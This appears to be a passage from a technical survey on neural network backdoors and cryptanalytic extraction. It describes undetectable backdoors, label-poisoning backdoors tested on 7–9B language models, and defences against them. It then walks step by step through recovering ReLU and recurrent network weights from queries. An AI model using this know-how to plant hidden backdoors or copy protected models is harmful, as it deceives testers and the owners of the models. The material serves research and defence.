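| Random ReLU network | one hidden layer of ReLUs with random weights | weights and training data | finding a faint sparse pattern in random data |

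In the two methods with random weights, the company can follow the agreed training procedure exactly and tamper only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because practitioners usually continue to train all of a network's weights. The signature method works on far more classifiers, but someone who inspects the network might notice the added check.

The methods also differ in what a tester can learn from seeing the backdoor in use. With the Fourier features, the attacker adds the same secret pattern to every input, so one example reveals the pattern. A signature is valid for only one message and doesn't help anyone forge a signature for another. The combination lock is more like the Fourier features, because anyone who sees it opened once knows the code.

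These results also limit what tests can show about adversarial examples. A company could start from a perfectly robust classifier and plant a backdoor that gives every input an adversarial example. If only the company can find these examples, outsiders' attacks will fail, just as they would on the original classifier.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a weaker attacker, who can influence training only through the labels of the training examples, can't achieve the same secrecy. Any procedure that plants such a backdoor must learn the rule that identifies triggers from those labels. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant the backdoor.

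Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded. When learning the rule was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. However, the proof assumes that the defender has labelled triggers to learn from. Someone testing an unfamiliar network has none, and finding the first one may be as hard as opening the combination lock.

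A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the classifier on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers, much like the randomised certificates for equilibrium networks. It works only if the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, and too much noise makes the classifier less accurate. For a network that keeps its state between inputs, adding noise only to the current input isn't enough, because the trigger may have arrived many steps earlier.

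## Recovering a network's weights from its answers

A tester who sees only a network's answers can miss a hidden behaviour. With the weights, the tester could look for it directly and run white-box attacks. Researchers can now work out the weights of a small feed-forward ReLU network from its answers alone, by locating the boundaries between the input regions where the network is linear.

### From a kink to a weight

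Suppose a black box computes f(x) = 2 · ReLU(3x − 6), and the attacker knows only that it contains one ReLU. The answers at x = 0 and x = 1 are both 0, so the slope there is 0. The answers at x = 4 and x = 5 are 12 and 18, so the slope there is 6. The line through the last two points reaches 0 at x = 2, which must be where the ReLU switches on.

The kink at 2 and the slope of 6 determine the function for every x, but they don't reveal the weights 3 and 2, because 6 · ReLU(x − 2) and ReLU(6x − 12) are the same function. The attacker can't learn from queries how the 6 is split between the two layers, but doesn't need to, since any of these versions is a perfect copy.

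When the network has more than one input, the attacker measures how much the slope along each input changes at the kink. If it changes by 6 along the first input and by −8 along the second, the unit's input weights are in the ratio 3 to −4. The position of the kink then gives the unit's constant on the same scale.

One thing is still missing. For every x,

2 · ReLU(3x − 6) = 6x − 12 + 2 · ReLU(6 − 3x)

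As x increases past 2, the unit on the left switches on and the one on the right switches off. Both produce the same kink, and in a larger network other units can supply the linear part 6x − 12. The attacker therefore can't tell from a kink alone on which side its unit is active, and has to find the sign of each unit's weights separately.

### Peeling off the layers

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended this idea to networks with several layers. The attack searches along random lines for kinks. At each kink, it computes the ratios of the weights of the unit that causes it, assuming that the unit is in the first layer. If it is, all of the unit's kinks give the same ratios. Kinks from deeper units give ratios that almost never agree, so the attack discards them.

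Once the attacker has the first layer, they can compute what the second layer receives for any input. They can then treat the rest as a network with one layer fewer and repeat the attack. This gets harder with depth. About half of the units in a layer are typically inactive at any given kink, which hides their connections to the next layer, so the attack must combine partial results from several kinks. Errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which prevented recovery of the third until the attack added a step to refine each layer before moving on.

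For a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units and 100,480 parameters, the attack needed about 3 million queries and less than an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁸. In deeper networks, however, finding the signs generally meant trying every combination, and a layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed the need for that search. Starting from a kink, they nudge the input in a direction that affects the chosen unit much more than its neighbours. The ReLU passes this change on if the unit is active and blocks it otherwise, so the output tends to move more on the active side. Testing 200 kinks per unit was usually enough to identify that side. Finding all the signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer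 for a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights.

That experiment recovered only the signs and assumed that the attacker already had everything else. As Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep*, the existing method for getting the rest failed beyond the third hidden layer. They fixed several causes of this failure and ran the complete attack on two networks, each with eight hidden layers of eight units. It took about 300 million queries for a digit classifier and 930 million for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attack recovered more than 99.6% of the weights that can affect the output, but the missing weights mattered for about a quarter of the input space. On a network with 16 units per layer, the attack got stuck at the seventh layer.

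### When the attacker sees only labels

When a network returns only its top label, an attacker can't see the slopes of its scores but can still find the decision boundary, where the label changes. This boundary is flat within each linear piece and usually bends where it crosses a crease, so the attacker can look for creases by following the boundary and checking for bends.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) introduced the first attack of this kind on ReLU networks, but it worked only on networks with up to four hidden units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) then reported extracting 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 network. However, its demonstration computed gradients from the network's weights instead of from queries, assumed that all earlier layers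 were known exactly, and skipped sorting the bends by unit, which would have taken weeks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) has since made that sorting several orders of magnitude faster.

A unit that is almost always active is another obstacle, because it produces hardly any bends. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that a single such unit can stop the attack, and that finding inputs that make it switch becomes exponentially harder with depth. Their solution is to recover the unit's weights together with those of the next layer.

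The same researchers completed the first label-only attack on trained networks that uses nothing but queries, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). The table compares it with the complete attacks that use scores:

| Attack | Attacker sees | Hidden layers | Queries | Quality of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | scores | 1 of 128 units | 3 million | nearly exact |
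| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | scores | 8 of 8 units | 300–930 million | accurate on about 74% of the input space |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | labels | 4 of 16 units | 5 billion | same label on 98.5–100% of random inputs |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | labels | 6 of 16 units | 106 billion | same label on 99.7–99.9% of random inputs |

At 1,000 queries per second, 106 billion queries would take more than three years, for a network with only about 14,000 parameters. Ito and colleagues compared the recovered weights with the true ones, as well as comparing labels. After rescaling, each hidden unit's recovered weights were within 10⁻⁵ of the true ones. Matching labels alone would be weak evidence that the attack had found the right weights, because agreement between two networks' predictions doesn't identify their parameters, as Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extraction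 meets Distillation*.

### Adding a loop, with a reset

All these attacks target feed-forward networks. They assume the attacker knows the number of layers and units, can enter any numbers, and gets the same answer to a repeated query. The original attack also needs every unit to be piecewise linear.

If the attacker can reset a recurrent network before each sequence, its answers are repeatable. Unrolled over time, a recurrent ReLU network is also still piecewise linear, but it can have far more pieces than its size suggests. Take a state s between 0 and 1 with the update

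s ← 2 · ReLU(s) − 4 · ReLU(s − 0.5)

This doubles s up to s = 0.5, after which the result falls back to 0 as s approaches 1. Each further step doubles the number of linear pieces, so two ReLUs produce 1,048,576 of them after 20 steps. The kinks are then about a millionth apart, and the queries that measure a slope must be even closer together.

The attacker can avoid this by keeping sequences short, because every time step uses the same weights. Suppose the earlier example gains a loop of unknown strength u:

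h_t = ReLU(3x_t + u · h_{t−1} − 6), with output 2h_t

After a reset to h_0 = 0, the attacker uses one-step queries and finds the same kink at 2 and slope of 6 as before. The attacker then works with the equivalent network h_t = ReLU(x_t + u · h_{t−1} − 2), with output 6h_t. A first input of 3 sets the state to 1, which moves the kink for the second input from 2 to 2 − u. If the kink appears at 1.5, then u is 0.5. Two steps therefore reveal the loop weight exactly, even though the original input and output weights remain unknown.

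With n units, each unit's kink shifts by an amount that depends on its n loop weights, so the attacker needs n first inputs that lead to sufficiently different states. The attacker needs longer sequences for units that affect the output only through other units. The calculation shows only that the loop adds no obstacle in principle, and a real attack would still face the problems with precision and inactive units that make deep feed-forward networks difficult to attack.

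LSTMs and GRUs have no kinks, because their units use smooth functions. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov considered piecewise linearity the one assumption their attack could not do without. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) has since extended extraction to several smooth functions, including the sigmoid used in LSTM gates. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) covers feed-forward blocks that multiply two signals together, as LSTM gates also do. Smoothness therefore protects a network less than it seemed to in 2020, though neither attack targets a network whose state changes over time.

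### Memory alone does not hide the weights

Engineers have long identified systems with memory from their responses. The simplest is the linear system

h_t = a · h_{t−1} + b · x_t, with output y_t = c · h_t

If the network's state starts at zero and its input is a single 1 followed by zeros, its outputs are cb, cab, ca²b and so on. If these are 6, 3 and 1.5, then a is 0.5 and cb is 6. As with the ReLU, nobody can tell how the 6 is split between b and c.

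For a state of n numbers, a, b and c become matrices A, B and C, and the responses to single pulses are CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. If the state contains nothing redundant, the first 2n of these determine the system's response to any input. They determine the matrices only up to a change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix P, the system with PAP⁻¹, PB and CP⁻¹ gives exactly the same answers, because its state stores the same information as linear combinations of the original n numbers.

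A nonlinear network allows much less freedom. Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993), studied continuous-time networks whose units all apply the same nonlinear function σ. *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, by the same researchers, gives analogous results for networks that run in steps:

h_t = σ(A · h_{t−1} + B · x_t), with output C · h_t

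Since σ acts on each unit separately, mixing the units' states generally changes the network's behaviour. Albertini and Sontag proved that if two such networks always give the same outputs for the same inputs, they have the same number of units and the same weights, apart from the order of the units and possible sign reversals. A tanh unit, for example, allows a sign reversal because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of its state and all its connections to the rest of the network leaves the outputs unchanged.

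The theorem excludes some exceptional networks and doesn't apply unchanged to ReLUs, which also allow the rescaling in the first example. Still, for a broad class of recurrent networks, behaviour narrows down the possible weights more than it does for linear systems.

### Identifiable in principle, expensive in practice

Albertini and Sontag's theorem compares networks' complete behaviour over every possible input sequence, and does not limit how many sequences an attacker has to try. The complete behaviour of the combination lock from the previous section reveals its secret, but an attacker who can enter only its ten symbols may need to try 10⁸ sequences before it opens.

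The difficulty of recovering the lock's secret depends heavily on which inputs the attacker may use. The ReLU version of the lock represents each symbol by setting one of ten inputs to 1 and the others to 0. If an attacker can set all ten to 2, the last unit computes ReLU(0 + 2 − 1) = 1, and the lock opens in one step. The attacker can then find which symbol the last unit responds to by resetting the lock and lowering one input at a time to 0. Once the attacker knows that symbol, two-step sequences reveal the one before it, and so on. Recovering the whole secret this way takes at most 80 sequences.

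To extract weights, an attacker has to measure slopes, which requires changing an input by a tiny amount. They can do this with the numbers that represent an image or a sound, but a language model usually accepts only whole tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

The length of the input sequences can also affect how hard a recurrent network is to recover. A standard measure of how hard a family of networks is to learn from examples is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. According to *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Recurrent Neural Networks*, bounds on this number can depend on the number of weights alone for feed-forward networks, but also depend on the length of the input for recurrent ones. These bounds concern learning from given examples, so an attacker who chooses the queries may do better.

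### Extracting an automaton

An attacker may be satisfied with a simple machine that behaves like the network. If the inputs are symbols and the output is yes or no, this machine can be a finite automaton like those Moore studied.

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm learns a finite-state machine through two kinds of query. One requests the machine's answer to any chosen sequence, starting from the reset state. The other proposes a complete machine, which a teacher either accepts or refutes with a sequence on which it is wrong. The algorithm treats two sequences as leading to different states if adding the same ending to both produces different answers. With such a teacher, the number of queries grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the teacher's counterexamples.

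*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a trained recurrent network as the teacher. Questions about single sequences are easy to answer by running the network. To check a proposed automaton, the method divides the network's state vectors into a finite number of groups and compares the resulting machine with the proposal. The paper reports accurate automata even for networks with large state vectors. But the check requires access to the internal state, so an attacker who sees only answers can't use it.

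A black-box alternative is to test the proposed automaton on many sequences. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) cites a testing-based method by Muškardin and colleagues for extracting simple models from recurrent networks and transformers. Without further assumptions, though, testing can miss a combination lock, and the extracted automaton would then lack the hidden behaviour.

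An automaton also gives little information about the weights. If the latch receives only the inputs 3, 0 and −3, it is a two-state machine that switches on, keeps its state or switches off. Changing its loop strength from 2 to 3 gives different weights but the same machine. Only inputs between those values can reveal the difference.

### Working without a reset

An attacker who can't reset a recurrent network's state can get even a slope wrong. Take a network that starts at s = 0, updates by s ← ReLU(0.5s + x), and outputs s. An input of 1 gives an output of 1. The attacker then enters 1.01 to measure the slope, but the old state adds 0.5, so the output is 1.51. The measured slope is 0.51/0.01 = 51, although the true slope from a fixed state is 1.

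In this network, the attacker can undo the effect of earlier queries. Each input of 0 halves the state, so their effect soon fades. A single input of −1 is faster, because it makes the sum negative, which the ReLU turns into exactly 0. One input of −1.5 or lower sets the latch to 0 whatever its state was. But an attacker who doesn't know the network has to find out which inputs reset it.

In *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, Rivest and Schapire (1989) solved a version of this problem for finite machines. A homing sequence is a series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine ends in. In the three-state machine from the previous section, the single input a is enough. If the output is 0, the machine is now in state 3, and if it is 1, the machine is in state 1. The tester still can't find out whether the machine started in state 1 or 2, but doesn't need to,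 because the current state is known.

Whenever the homing sequence produces the same output, the machine ends in the same state, so Angluin's algorithm can start from that state. Rivest and Schapire's method runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each possible output. It doesn't need a homing sequence in advance, because it can use contradictory answers to detect that its current candidate is too short and to work out how to extend it.

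Their method still needs a teacher to check the finished automaton. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* removes the need for a teacher when random inputs soon take the machine through every state. That excludes the combination lock, where random symbols would take at least 10⁸ steps on average to reach the open state. Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1996), in *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks*, also learn automata without a reset. They allow any connections between states, provided the states' outputs are typical of random ones. The lock fails this condition too, since eight of its nine states give the same output.

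*hW-inference of non Resettable State Machines* (Halm, 2021) shows that a more recent method for machines without a reset can run forever, and proposes a version that always finishes if the tester supplies a homing sequence.

After running a homing sequence, the tester knows which state the machine is in but can't always return it to an earlier one. For example, if a query permanently opens a lock, the tester can no longer study the closed lock on that copy. An attacker has the same problem with a network that keeps learning while it is in use, because each query may change the weights the attacker is trying to measure.
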